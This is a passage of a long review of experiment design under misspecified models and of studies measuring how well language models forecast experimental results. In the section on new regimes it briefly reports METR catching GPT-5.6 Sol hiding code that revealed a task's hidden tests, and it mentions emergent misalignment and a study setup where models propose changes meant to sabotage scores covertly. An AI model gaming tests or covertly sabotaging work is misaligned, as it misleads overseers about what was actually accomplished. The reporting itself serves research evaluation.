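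Researchers don't know the true model, so Catanach and Das suggest using a set of plausible ones. If the group averaged over the two models and gave the true curve a weight of 1%, the measurement at x = 3 would be worth about 1.6 bits. Alternatively, the group could calculate how the generalized gain responds to small changes in its own model. That requires a parameter to vary, and somebody would have to think of adding one for a bend.

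Catanach and Das also propose *expected discriminatory information*, which scores an experiment by how well its data would distinguish the model from an alternative. It is meant to detect an error in the model, whereas the generalized gain is meant to limit the damage from one. They apply both criteria to a simplified system of a spring, a mass and a damper, and to a model of an F-16 aircraft. Both criteria are useful if the group suspects a particular alternative, but neither can measure the value of ruling out an error that nobody has thought of.

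### Giving less weight to surprising data

Barlas and colleagues do not ask researchers to list the alternatives. They replace Bayes' rule with an update that trusts the data less:

new belief in θ ∝ old belief in θ × exp(−ω × loss(θ, x, y))

The loss measures how badly θ fits the result y, and the learning rate ω sets how much influence the data have. The updated beliefs form a *Gibbs posterior*, which is the ordinary Bayesian posterior when ω is 1 and the loss is the negative logarithm of p(y | θ, x). To value an experiment, Barlas and colleagues calculate how far each possible result would move the beliefs (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and average over the results, giving more weight to those that fit the model well than to those that look contaminated.

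One of their loss functions also reduces the influence of outliers on the update. It multiplies the influence of a result by a factor proportional to

1 / √(1 + (y − γ)²/c²)

where γ is the expected result and c sets how quickly the weight falls.

They tested the method on four simulated problems: fitting a line, timing the doses in a drug study, learning a person's preferences from choices between baskets of goods, and searching for two hidden sources. In each problem the model was either correct, or wrong because the data contained outliers or because the noise had a different distribution from the one in the model.

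- In the search, the method handled outliers better than standard design did. It also did better than standard design combined with the robust update, so the choice of experiments contributed to the improvement.
- In the drug study, where each result had a 50% chance of being an outlier, the outlier-resistant loss often gave the best forecasts. It fell behind standard design when the model was correct, because it learned more slowly.
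- A simpler loss that only lowered the learning rate did worse in the drug study as data accumulated, if the model was wrong.
- In line fitting, most methods performed similarly and measured at the ends of the range.

In every test, the model had the right kind of relationship between design and outcome, and only the noise was wrong. The method could do harm if the true relationship has a bend that the model doesn't allow. If c equals the standard deviation of the forecast, as earlier work suggested, the factor for a measurement of 1.5 at x = 3 would be only about one fifteenth of its maximum, so the method would treat the most important result in the example like a faulty reading.

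Barlas and colleagues found a milder version of this problem. With few data, c could shrink before the model's predictions were reliable, so good measurements were treated as outliers. They made c shrink on a preset schedule instead, which improved the line-fitting results substantially, but a preset schedule still can't distinguish errors caused by a faulty instrument from those caused by a wrong theory.

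### Preparing for the worst case

Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat the choice of experiments as a game. The researchers choose a design, and an imaginary opponent then changes the process that generates the data so as to make the experiment as uninformative as possible. A misspecification budget ρ limits the opponent to processes q that are close to the researchers' model p:

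average over designs of KL(q ‖ p) ≤ ρ

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best design is the one with the highest expected gain after the opponent has done its worst. Abdulsamad and colleagues show that the solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1, which falls as the budget grows. The robust value of an experiment is

gain_α(x) = α/(α − 1) × log2 { average over y of [ average over θ of (p(y | θ, x) / p(y | x))^α ]^(1/α) }

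The robust value approaches the ordinary expected gain as α approaches 1, and falls to zero for every experiment as α approaches 0. For α close to 1, it is roughly the ordinary expected gain minus a penalty that grows with how much the gain varies across outcomes. The corresponding update raises p(y | θ, x) to the power α, so the data count for less, as they do under a low learning rate in Barlas and colleagues' method.

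Abdulsamad and colleagues ran 10,000 simulated experiments on each of two problems. In the first, the model was a straight line with normal noise, but the real noise produced more extreme values. The second was an A/B test, which estimates the success rates of two variants. The real counts varied more than the model assumed. The table gives the error of the final estimates.

| α | Line, random designs | Line, best designs | A/B test, random designs | A/B test, best designs |
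|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.487 | 0.591 | 0.256 | 0.098 | 0.089 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

Robustness reduced the error by a third in the A/B test but by only 4% when fitting a line with well-chosen designs. It also made the stated uncertainty better calibrated in both problems. However, the preferred designs could be odd. In a version of the A/B test with 100 subjects, the robust criterion at α = 0.147 assigned all 100 to one variant, so the estimate for the other relied on the prior alone. The average error was still lower than with the standard design.

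Lowering α never raises an experiment's value, so this remedy can't correct the value of an undervalued experiment. For the straight line, the formula reduces to ½ log2(1 + α·s²/σ²). With α = 0.5, the value of the measurement at x = 3 falls from 0.005 to 0.003 bits.

A larger budget would not help either. If the group ran only the experiment at x = 3, the budget would have to be at least 161 bits to admit the true curve there. But with less than 0.01 bits, the opponent can already make the result independent of the line's height, which reduces the experiment's worst-case value to zero. The criterion protects researchers from relying on experiments that look better than they are. The bent curve instead makes an experiment look worse than it is, and unlike the first error, this one doesn't correct itself.

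Abdulsamad and colleagues describe α as a subjective choice and leave open how to adjust it as data arrive. They also warn that worst-case designs can be too conservative.

### Widening the set of hypotheses

Another approach, used in work that Abdulsamad and colleagues mention, is to add a flexible component, such as a Gaussian process, to the original model. In the line example, the component would be an unknown deviation from the line that is close to zero where the line has fitted well and uncertain elsewhere. If its standard deviation at x = 3 is 0.1, the same as the noise, the expected gain there is about 0.5 bits even after 10,000 points.

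The size of the deviation is hard to choose. Data between 0 and 1 show that the line works there, but they are little help in estimating how far off it might be at x = 3. Assuming a small deviation brings back the original problem, while assuming a large one makes every remote experiment look valuable, including those that answer no question the group cares about.

Language models can suggest specific hypotheses instead. In the system that Yuh and colleagues built, a language model proposes equations with unknown constants, and a numerical program does the statistics:

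1. The program fits each equation to the data and calculates how well the data support it.
2. It reports the results to the language model, including where each equation's predictions miss.
3. The language model proposes new equations. For example, it may suggest a curve if a line's errors follow a curved pattern.
4. The program fits the new equations, keeps those with the most support and chooses the next experiment by its expected gain.

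Yuh and colleagues note that if the true equation is missing from the candidates, neither updating the probabilities nor collecting more data will add it. Their system had the lowest final prediction error on four sets of simulated tasks, covering enzyme reactions, ecological and statistical processes, forces and motion, and altered physical laws. It also found the exact form of the true equation more often than the other methods. Every method used the same language model, and on three of the four sets the researchers hid the task's subject and variable names so that the model could not recall the answer.

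An earlier study by Gandhi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding a statistical model to a language model. Yuh and colleagues attribute their better results to the loop, in which the numerical results shape the next proposals.

This approach can add a hypothesis from outside the original set. Suppose the language model proposes a line that goes flat at an unknown point, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10. The data between 0 and 1 rule out only about a tenth of those points. Yuh and colleagues' system gives all equations equal starting weights, so the new one would have a probability of about 47% after those data. The expected gain at x = 3 would rise to more than half a bit, about a hundred times its value under the line alone.

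But the language model has to propose the flat line first, and the feedback in step 2 doesn't prompt it to, because the errors between 0 and 1 show no pattern. In the simulated tasks, the truth was always an equation someone had written into a simulator, which is easier to find than an unknown effect in a new kind of training.

Even after someone proposes the right hypothesis, the starting weights matter. In the earlier example of a change in training that may not work in large models, a preference for simplicity initially made the theory with that exception about a million times less likely than the simpler theory. Even if the two theories predicted opposite results for a large model with certainty, the expected gain from running the experiment on a large model would be only 0.00002 bits. A predictor can therefore include the right hypothesis and still never recommend the experiment that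 would confirm it.

### A learned simulator that chose well

The best evidence that learned predictors can choose informative experiments comes from biology. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, assembled 96,000 hypotheses from published data in three domains:

- whether a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells
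- whether a line of cancer cells depends on a particular gene, which researchers test by disabling it
- whether a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a given direction

Each hypothesis came with the results of up to 16 related experiments. Igoe and colleagues trained a language model with 30 billion parameters to estimate the probability that the hypothesis was true. They trained a second copy of the same base model as a simulator that generates a plausible result for an experiment.

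To value a candidate experiment, they first ask the trained model for the probability p that the experiment will support the narrower claim it tests directly. The simulator then produces one supportive and one unsupportive result, and the trained model revises its belief in the main hypothesis after each:

gain ≈ present uncertainty − p × uncertainty after support − (1 − p) × uncertainty after no support

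Suppose the main hypothesis has a 50% probability, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. The experiment has a 40% chance of a supportive result, which would raise the probability to 80%. Otherwise, the probability would fall to 30%. The remaining uncertainty would be 0.72 bits in the first case and 0.88 bits in the second, so the expected gain is 1 − 0.4 × 0.72 − 0.6 × 0.88, or 0.18 bits.

The test used 512 held-out hypotheses in each domain. Each hypothesis had 16 candidate experiments, with their results hidden. The other methods were choosing at random, asking a language model directly to pick an experiment, and doing the same calculation with results drawn from the training data instead of simulated ones.

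| How the first experiment was chosen | Information gained (bits) |
|---|---|
| Calculated gain, trained simulator | 0.155 |
| Calculated gain, results from the training data | 0.131 |
| Best directly prompted model | at most 0.062 |
| Random | 0.023 |

The simulator's choices yielded about 2.5 times as much information as those of the best prompted model. The prompted models included Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the trained model, which did no better than the others when simply asked to choose. The simulator's advantage therefore came from explicitly calculating the information gain, since good probabilities alone were not enough.

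Igoe and colleagues calculated information gained with one of their own trained models, which may favor choices based on a closely related model. They also tracked how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose, and the simulator's advantage looks smaller on that measure. It needed 30–40% fewer experiments than random choice but was only slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5. In the drug domain, the best methods were statistically tied even on information gained.

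All 16 candidate experiments were new to the models, but someone had already run each of them, and they were of the same kinds as those in the training data, which had 32,000 examples for each domain. Choosing well among them is like choosing well between x = 0 and x = 1.

In a separate test that came closer to a new setting, Igoe and colleagues trained a version of the probability model on two domains and tried it on the third. It kept 70% of the full model's performance on the drug data but only 26% on the genetic variants. Its probabilities were still about right on average, possibly because exactly half of the hypotheses in every domain were true, but it became worse at telling likely hypotheses from unlikely ones. Choosing an experiment requires that ability, because the calculation depends on how each possible result would change the probability of one particular hypothesis.

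## How well language models predict experiments

Language models can forecast an experiment's result from its written description alone, because they are trained on a great deal of research. Since 2025, several teams have compared these forecasts with measured results in machine learning. Some asked only which of two ideas would work better, while others asked for an exact score, which is closer to what the research group would need to record a forecast instead of running the experiment.

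### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) gave models two research ideas and a set of benchmarks, and asked which idea would do better on more of the benchmarks. One pair was two methods of jailbreaking, or getting a model to break its own rules. Wen and colleagues took the ideas and results from conference papers, compared only ideas tested in the same paper, dropped ties, and had people check the 1,585 test pairs. In each pair, at least one idea had appeared after 1 June 2024, when the training data of their main model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, ended.

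Without further training, GPT-4.1 chose correctly in about 52% of pairs, and the other leading models tested did about the same. GPT-4.1 reached 77% after it was fine-tuned on 6,000 older pairs and combined with a program that searched for related papers.

Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, which may be too harsh. They asked about each pair twice, once with the ideas in each order, and counted the pair as wrong if the two answers disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would score 25%. If GPT-4.1 gave conflicting answers on a quarter of the pairs, it was right on about 69% of the others.

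The training worked only when it used outcomes alone. When GPT-4.1 learned to write out its own reasoning before answering, its accuracy was 48%. Wen and colleagues suspect the reasoning was too poor to learn from. The version that worked gives only an answer, with no reasoning for a researcher to check.

The trained system was right on 29 (64.4%) of 45 difficult pairs about language processing. The majority vote of five experts was right on 22 (48.9%), although two thirds of the experts had published on the topic they judged. The gap could be partly luck. The best expert on each topic reached 60%, but Wen and colleagues identified those experts from their scores on the same pairs.

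Researchers seldom write up methods that failed, so published ideas are a selected group. A small test avoided this problem by using 33 pairs of unpublished ideas for prompting language models. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The system picked the winner in 21 pairs, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least as well about one time in twelve. If the system's true accuracy on such ideas were still 77%, a result this low would occur only about one time in twenty, so the system is probably less accurate on unpublished ideas.

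Wen and colleagues also checked whether the system used shortcuts, such as a preference for complicated methods. A language model proposed 289 features that might sway the system. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the winning idea had the feature and 69% on pairs where the losing idea had it. The system therefore relied partly on such features or on something correlated with them, but did not depend on any one of them.

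### Forecasting the size of a change

A choice between two ideas does not indicate how much either would help. Bansal and colleagues asked for a number instead. They used eight past contests from Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions, with tasks such as recognizing dog breeds and predicting taxi fares. The procedure had four steps:

1. Start from a working solution that would rank near the middle of the contest.
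2. Have three language models each propose 12 changes per task, half meant to improve the score and half meant to worsen it without looking like sabotage.
3. Have the same model write the code for each change, run it once and record the new score.
4. Show five language models the task, the current code and score, the idea and the exact code change, and have each forecast the new score.

This produced 288 ideas, and 269 remained after Bansal and colleagues removed failed runs and unusable forecasts. To compare tasks with different scoring systems, they divided every change by σ, the standard deviation of the measured changes on that task.

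The main measure was R², the share of the variation in forecasts that a straight-line relationship with the outcomes explains. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best with 0.49, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 0.41 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 0.38. Two models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 0.18 and 0.13. All five were better at forecasting whether a score would rise or fall. Opus 5.5 got the direction right for 82% of the ideas and Kimi K3 for 69%.

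An R² of 0.49 is quite useful for ranking ideas. In a simple model with normally distributed outcomes, the idea a predictor ranks first has, on average, √R² times the best idea's advantage over the average idea. This fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

Forecast accuracy varied greatly between the eight tasks. For Opus 5.5, R² was 0.94 on detecting toxic comments but 0.39 on dog breeds. For GPT-6 Astra, it ranged from 0.81 on a table of made-up data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. A research group that knew only Astra's overall score of 0.38 would not expect its leaf forecasts to be nearly worthless.

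Individual forecasts were just as uneven. In a contest to predict which requests for free pizza succeed, one idea was to record whether the giver's username was known. Opus 5.5 forecast an improvement of 2.96σ, and the measured improvement was 2.75σ. In a dog breed task, one idea was to start training from a classifier with ten times stronger regularization. Astra proposed it as a change that would hurt the score, and Opus 5.5 forecast a loss of 1.29σ, but the score improved by 1.00σ.

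A model also makes an implicit forecast when it proposes a change. When the goal was to improve the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's ideas did, compared with 62% of Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. More reasoning improved the explicit forecasts of the three strongest models. For example, Opus 5.5's R² rose from 0.35 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.49 at its highest.

Some of the remaining error is noise, because Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so they do not know how high a perfect predictor would have scored. Differences in how an idea is implemented probably contributed little. When two models separately implemented the same 66 ideas, their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them.

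### Do the models underestimate large changes?

Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model they tested systematically underestimates how much an idea will change the score. They fitted a line to the forecasts against the outcomes and found slopes well below 1. The slope for Opus 5.5 was 0.61, so for ideas that improved the score by 2σ, it forecast an average gain of about 1.2σ.

An accurate but imperfect predictor should produce a slope below 1. Suppose each outcome is the sum of a predictable part and an unpredictable part, such as noise, and that both parts vary equally. The best possible predictor forecasts the first part perfectly. Among ideas that gain 2σ, on average 1σ comes from the predictable part and 1σ from the unpredictable part, so the average forecast is 1σ. The slope of forecast against gain is therefore 0.5, even though ideas with a forecast of 1σ do gain 1σ on average.

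The general rule follows from the formulas for the two possible lines, where cov is the covariance of forecasts and outcomes and var is a variance:

slope of forecasts on outcomes = cov / var(outcomes)

slope of outcomes on forecasts = cov / var(forecasts)

R² = cov² / [var(outcomes) × var(forecasts)]

R² is the product of the slope of forecasts regressed on outcomes and the slope of outcomes regressed on forecasts. Numerical forecasts are calibrated when the average outcome for each forecast value equals that value. This makes the slope of outcomes on forecasts 1, so the slope of forecasts on outcomes equals R². A calibrated predictor with an R² of 0.49 would have a slope of 0.49 on Bansal and colleagues' graph, which is less steep than Opus 5.5's slope of 0.61.

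Dividing R² by the published slope gives the slope of the regression with the two variables swapped. The values in the last column of the table are calculated from the paper's numbers, and Bansal and colleagues do not report them.

| Model | R² | Slope of forecasts on outcomes | Slope of outcomes on forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
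| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 |

When Opus 5.5 forecast a gain of 1σ, the average gain was about 0.80σ. All five slopes are below 1, so the forecasts were somewhat too extreme. If the 269 ideas were independent, the standard error of the 0.80 would be about 0.05, but the real uncertainty is probably larger because ideas for the same task have much in common.

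When the research group decides whether to skip an experiment, it knows the forecast but not the outcome, so it needs the last column. If it multiplied Opus 5.5's forecasts by 1.64 to correct the supposed underestimation, the published slope would rise to 1, but ideas with a rescaled forecast of 2σ would gain only about 1σ on average. Multiplying the original forecasts by 0.8 would make them about right on average for ideas like these, although the best factor could differ from task to task.

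Bansal and colleagues are still right that the forecasts were too small for the ideas that turned out to have the largest effects. A group hoping for a breakthrough should expect its forecast to look modest. Rescaling the forecasts cannot fix this, because the predictor would have to get better at identifying which ideas will have large effects.

### Adding records of past experiments

The five models in that test had no records of earlier experiments. Wang and colleagues measured how much such records help. In their main tests, Claude Opus 5 forecast the gain from each experiment, with or without a list of past experiments and results in its input. They scored the forecasts by *rank correlation*, which is 1 if the forecasts put the experiments in exactly the right order and 0 if the forecast order is unrelated to the actual order.

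In five of the nine research settings, the records came from the same setting as the experiments being forecast. The nearest-neighbor method in the table is the simple method from the Muon example, which forecasts a result from the most similar past records.

| Setting | Records supplied | Experiments forecast | Rank correlation without records | With records | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
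| Pretraining a small language model | 320 | 160 | 0.62 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Pretraining a diffusion language model | 536 | 125 | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Training on mathematics | 180 | 100 | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Reinforcement learning for code | 34 | 115 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| Speeding up a finished model | 457 | 98 | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

With records, the average correlation rose from 0.51 to 0.77. Records helped in every setting, and the language model used them better than the nearest-neighbor method did. The correlation with records was lowest for reinforcement learning, which had by far the fewest records. This fits the second and third steps of the argument, but one case is not enough to establish that the shortage of records caused the low correlation.

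In the first of these settings, Wang and colleagues also compared 13 language models. Their rank correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without them. More reasoning made little difference. Without records, Opus 5 went from 0.61 at its lowest reasoning setting to 0.65 at its highest, but with records it reached 0.89 at the lowest setting. If the same holds elsewhere, a more capable model will not fully make up for missing evidence about a new training method.

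Records from other settings also helped. Wang and colleagues gave 244 records from four pretraining settings to Opus 5 and had it forecast 71 experiments in a fifth. They removed the same experiments and close variants from the records. Errors in the next table are in bits per byte. The last column is an estimate of the average error a perfect forecaster would still make because of noise, based on how much the reference model's score varied across three repeated runs.

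| Setting forecast | Rank correlation without records | With records from the other four | Nearest neighbors | Average error without records | Average error with records | Error from noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo3-100M | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.0111 | 0.0093 | 0.0043 |
| OLMo3-190M | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.0079 | 0.0086 | 0.0041 |
| Qwen3 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.0092 | 0.0078 | 0.0040 |
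| Marin | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.0094 | 0.0082 | 0.0027 |
| Nanochat | 0.57 | 0.71 | −0.17 | 0.0279 | 0.0270 | 0.0045 |

The average rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.73, though the 95% interval for the improvement includes zero for OLMo3-190M and Marin. Nearest-neighbor forecasts averaged 0.36 and tended to rank the Nanochat experiments in the wrong order. Their failures on Nanochat included the Muon variant.

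The forecasts predicted the order of the experiments better than the size of their effects. In the first four settings, the average error with records was two to three times what noise would produce. On Nanochat it was about six times what noise would produce, and 244 records hardly reduced it. The rank correlation on Nanochat was 0.71, which is high enough to help a group choose what to run. But if the group recorded the forecasts as results, they would be off by an average of 0.027 bits per byte, which is large compared with the 0.036 change from the Muon variant.

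Wang and colleagues also tested the forecasts as a way to choose experiments. Each method picked three experiments to run from each pool of 16 candidates. The loss from missing the best candidate averaged 0.0111 bits per byte for random picks, 0.0025 for Opus 5 without records and 0.0012 with records from other settings. In simulated research programs with eight rounds of three experiments, starting with records from the same setting improved the best result by 15.8%, and records from other settings improved it by 11.6%. Here every chosen experiment still ran or had already run, so a bad forecast could at most waste a choice.

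### How much of the error is noise

These figures are hard to judge without knowing how well anyone could predict the results. *TasteVal* estimates that limit. In its main test, AI models and human experts designed series of experiments to solve research problems, such as selecting data for pretraining. In a separate test, language models forecast the scores of 1,173 of those experiments, from 120 runs on four problems. For each forecast, the models received the problem, a description of the experiment, and the descriptions and scores of at least two earlier experiments in the same run.

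The error measure divides the amount a forecast was off by by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. For example, if scores had been changing by 2 points at a time and a forecast was off by 1 point, the error would be 0.5. Predicting that the last score would repeat gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting that the best score so far would repeat gave 0.561.

To find the lowest error a forecaster could achieve, the researchers ran 24 of the experiments nine more times each. They calculated that a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of 0.211. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.608. Language models have closed about half the gap between the two, which puts their error at about 0.41. In the example with steps of 2 points, the models would miss by about 0.8 points, compared with 1.2 for repeating the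 last score and 0.4 for the forecaster who knew the true averages.

Measured from the stricter baseline of 0.561, the models have closed about 43% of the gap. The real room for improvement is smaller than the gap suggests, because 0.211 is a lower bound on the noise that leaves out differences in how a programmer might implement the description. The error has fallen by about 0.05 a year since GPT-4 Turbo, and *TasteVal* extrapolates that models would close 90% of the gap by October 2030.

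The scoring counts every error above 2 as 2, so that a few extreme misses do not dominate the average. A forecast that is off by three times the usual change therefore gets the same score as one that is off by thirty times. This is reasonable for comparing models, but for rare surprises it hides the size of the worst mistakes, which the research group would most want to avoid.

### Telling which experiments are predictable

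Even a predictor with large average errors would be safe to use if it could identify which of its forecasts to trust. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested this outside machine learning, using 405 questions about the results of experiments in biology, physics and chemistry, all drawn from papers published after March 2025. The questions called for a multiple-choice answer, a number or a description of the result. The models had no web access, so they could not look up the papers.

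The 15 models tested were:

- OpenAI's o3, o3-mini, o4-mini and GPT-5.2
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5
- Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 3 Flash and 3 Pro
- Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B
- Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Qwen 3 235B
- DeepSeek v3

The models answered between 14% and 26% of the questions correctly, while human experts in the relevant fields answered about 20% correctly. Random guessing would have scored only a little lower than the weakest models. Two fifths of the questions were multiple-choice with three or four options, so if each had one right option, guessing on those alone would have earned 10–13% overall.

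Models and experts also rated from 1 to 5 how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The models' accuracy was about 20% whatever rating they gave. Their confidence ratings were no more informative, and they often reported high confidence in wrong answers. The experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on questions they rated impossible to predict to about 80% on those they rated very feasible.

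Models also did better on questions that the experts considered feasible to predict, so some results were easier for both experts and models, but the models failed to recognize which. Sehwag and colleagues also gave the models background facts that experts had chosen. This raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points but barely changed the models' stated confidence, which suggests that their confidence depended little on the evidence available.

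This difference would decide whether the research group could skip any experiments. If its predictor behaved like the models, no rating would identify a set of forecasts worth relying on. If it behaved like the experts, the group could rely on the forecasts with the top rating, but these would be few, and about one in five would still be wrong. The experts were right 20% of the time overall and at least 5% of the time at every rating, so they can have given the top rating to at most a fifth of the questions.

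The newest of the 15 models in SciPredict came out in December 2025, and models have since become much better at designing experiments. *TasteVal* measures this by the computation a model needs to match the best human attempt. GPT-5.2, which was in SciPredict, was about 0.28 times as efficient as the experts, while Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient. This progress may not have made models better at judging their own forecasts. In *TasteVal*, the strongest experts measured how much results varied between repeated runs and ignored any improvement smaller than that, while Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

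The later studies of machine learning do not answer this question, because they did not ask models for their confidence. In biology, Igoe and colleagues' model had a weakness similar to that of SciPredict's models. It became worse at telling likely hypotheses from unlikely ones in a domain it had not trained on.

### A better record in social science

Language models seem to do better at predicting how people will respond. In the *Nature* paper *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) used models to simulate the participants. According to Wang and colleagues, the predicted effects correlated substantially with the measured ones but were systematically too large.

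The social-science and chemistry results are scored differently, so they don't show that social science is several times easier to predict. SciPredict counts a numerical forecast as right only if it falls within a range that experts set in advance. The social-science score is a correlation, which would be perfect even if every forecast were exactly twice the true effect, though most of those forecasts would miss such a range. The social-science result is evidence that models can rank experiments by effect size, as they partly could in Wang and colleagues' tests.

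Bansal and colleagues mention the overestimated effects in social science and report underestimated ones in machine learning. Reversing the regression removes the conflict between these results. In both fields, forecasters could improve the predictions by shrinking them.

A consistent overestimate is also one of the less dangerous errors. If the forecasts were always double the true value, researchers could learn this from a few real experiments and halve the other forecasts, though they would have to check that the factor stayed the same in new kinds of experiment. Halving would not have fixed Opus 5.5's forecast for stronger regularization on dog breeds, because it got the direction wrong.

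### Experiments outside these tests

The machine learning studies cannot directly test the argument's third step, which concerns stated uncertainty. Wen and colleagues collected choices, Wang and colleagues collected median forecasts, and Bansal and colleagues and *TasteVal* collected single scores. None asked for a 90% interval or the probability that a change would help. The slope of 0.80 for Opus 5.5 shows that its forecasts were too extreme on average, but two forecasts of the same size may deserve very different amounts of trust, and nobody asked the model to distinguish them. SciPredict asked for confidence on a five-point scale, so its results show that the ratings were uninformative but do not give a calibration error.

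The evidence on transfer between settings is also narrow. Wang and colleagues tested it only among five small language models (100 to 190 million parameters) trained to predict the next piece of text, a limit they acknowledge. Their reinforcement-learning results relied on records from that same setting, so they do not show whether pretraining records would have helped there. The Kaggle contests in Bansal and colleagues' study are also public, so the models may have read about successful solutions during training.

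Truly new methods are missing. *TasteVal* had Claude Fable 5.0, with web access, compare 540 final solutions from 18 models with the existing literature. Claude sorted them into known recipes with new settings, combinations of known parts, known parts with a structural change, and solutions with at least one invented part. No solution fell into the last group, and a search through about 1,600 further experiments from the most successful runs also found no inventions.

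The human experts also invented nothing in their final solutions, of which 20% were known recipes, 72% combinations and 8% structural changes. The short budget of 40 chip-hours and the choice of problems may have favored known methods, so the result is weak evidence about whether AI systems can invent. The 1,173 experiments in the forecasting test came from the same runs, so the error of 0.41 is evidence about forecasting combinations and adjustments of known methods. A new training method could be harder to forecast.

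Two of the studies also removed experiments that had failed to run properly, because they had no valid score to compare with the forecast. A group planning real experiments would have to forecast those failures too. A new method is more likely than a familiar one to crash or give no usable result, so leaving out failures probably makes forecasting look easier than it would be in a new regime.

All the headline figures are averages over experiments that researchers or models happened to propose, and none of the studies sorts its forecasts by how much each experiment would have taught. A predictor could reach an R² of 0.49 by being right about routine changes, even if it were wrong about most of the results that would have changed a researcher's mind. A partial check may be possible because Bansal and colleagues have released their ideas and outcomes, and five models forecast every outcome.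 Someone could measure whether the forecasts were worse where the models disagreed, which would be a first test of the third step on machine-learning experiments.

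## New regimes of training and capability

Past experiments can be used to predict new ones only while the patterns in their results continue. A *regime change* is a change in training methods, scale or capabilities after which patterns fitted to earlier records no longer hold. Suppose a research group fits a rule to its records, and 90% of held-out results fall inside the rule's 90% prediction intervals. If the group then changes how it trains its models and only half of the new results fall inside, the regime has changed for that rule.

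If a model ten times larger scores about what the rule predicted, the old regime still holds. A trend can also break when scale is growing no faster than before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models have gained on a combined benchmark index at about 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributes most of the acceleration to AI itself. The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* says that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the results from public models alone could be read as a single jump followed by growth at the old rate.

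Regime changes can have several causes:

- **A larger model.** *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) tested 12 open models for emergent misalignment, a harmful side effect of fine-tuning discussed below. Only two showed it consistently, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Records from smaller models would have suggested little danger.
- **A new training method.** In *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, a predictor trained on past runs did well on pretraining and fine-tuning but worse than assuming no change on reinforcement learning.
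- **A capability that makes new behavior possible.** METR (2026) caught OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol hiding code in its intermediate submissions that revealed a task's hidden tests. A rule that treats a passed test as a solved task fails for a model that can do this.

A change can break one regularity but not another. For example, a larger model may predict text exactly as well as expected and still do something no smaller model did.

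### Smooth losses and irregular scores

Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. It often follows a smooth curve in the training compute C:

loss = L₀ + a × C^(−b)

L₀ is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes. If the loss above L₀ is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 in three runs, each with ten times the compute of the one before, it should be about 0.51 in the next.

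Ganguli and colleagues observed in 2022 that large models are predictable in their overall loss but unpredictable in their specific capabilities. The same year, Caballero and colleagues proposed describing scaling data with a curve made of several power laws joined by bends. Such a curve can fit a bend that is already in the data, but the points before a sharp bend may not be enough to predict it.

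*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear trend, or had no trend. The paper sorted tasks by the shape of their curves and did not measure forecasting errors, so 39% is not the success rate of predictions. But the results show that a group can't assume a smooth curve for a task it has not yet examined.

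Small differences in procedure also affected the trends. Ten of the tasks appeared in a second study that had trained models on some of the same text, and three of the ten showed a different trend there. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, improved steadily in one study but rose and fell in the other, which used fewer answer choices per question. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, one study found no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses.

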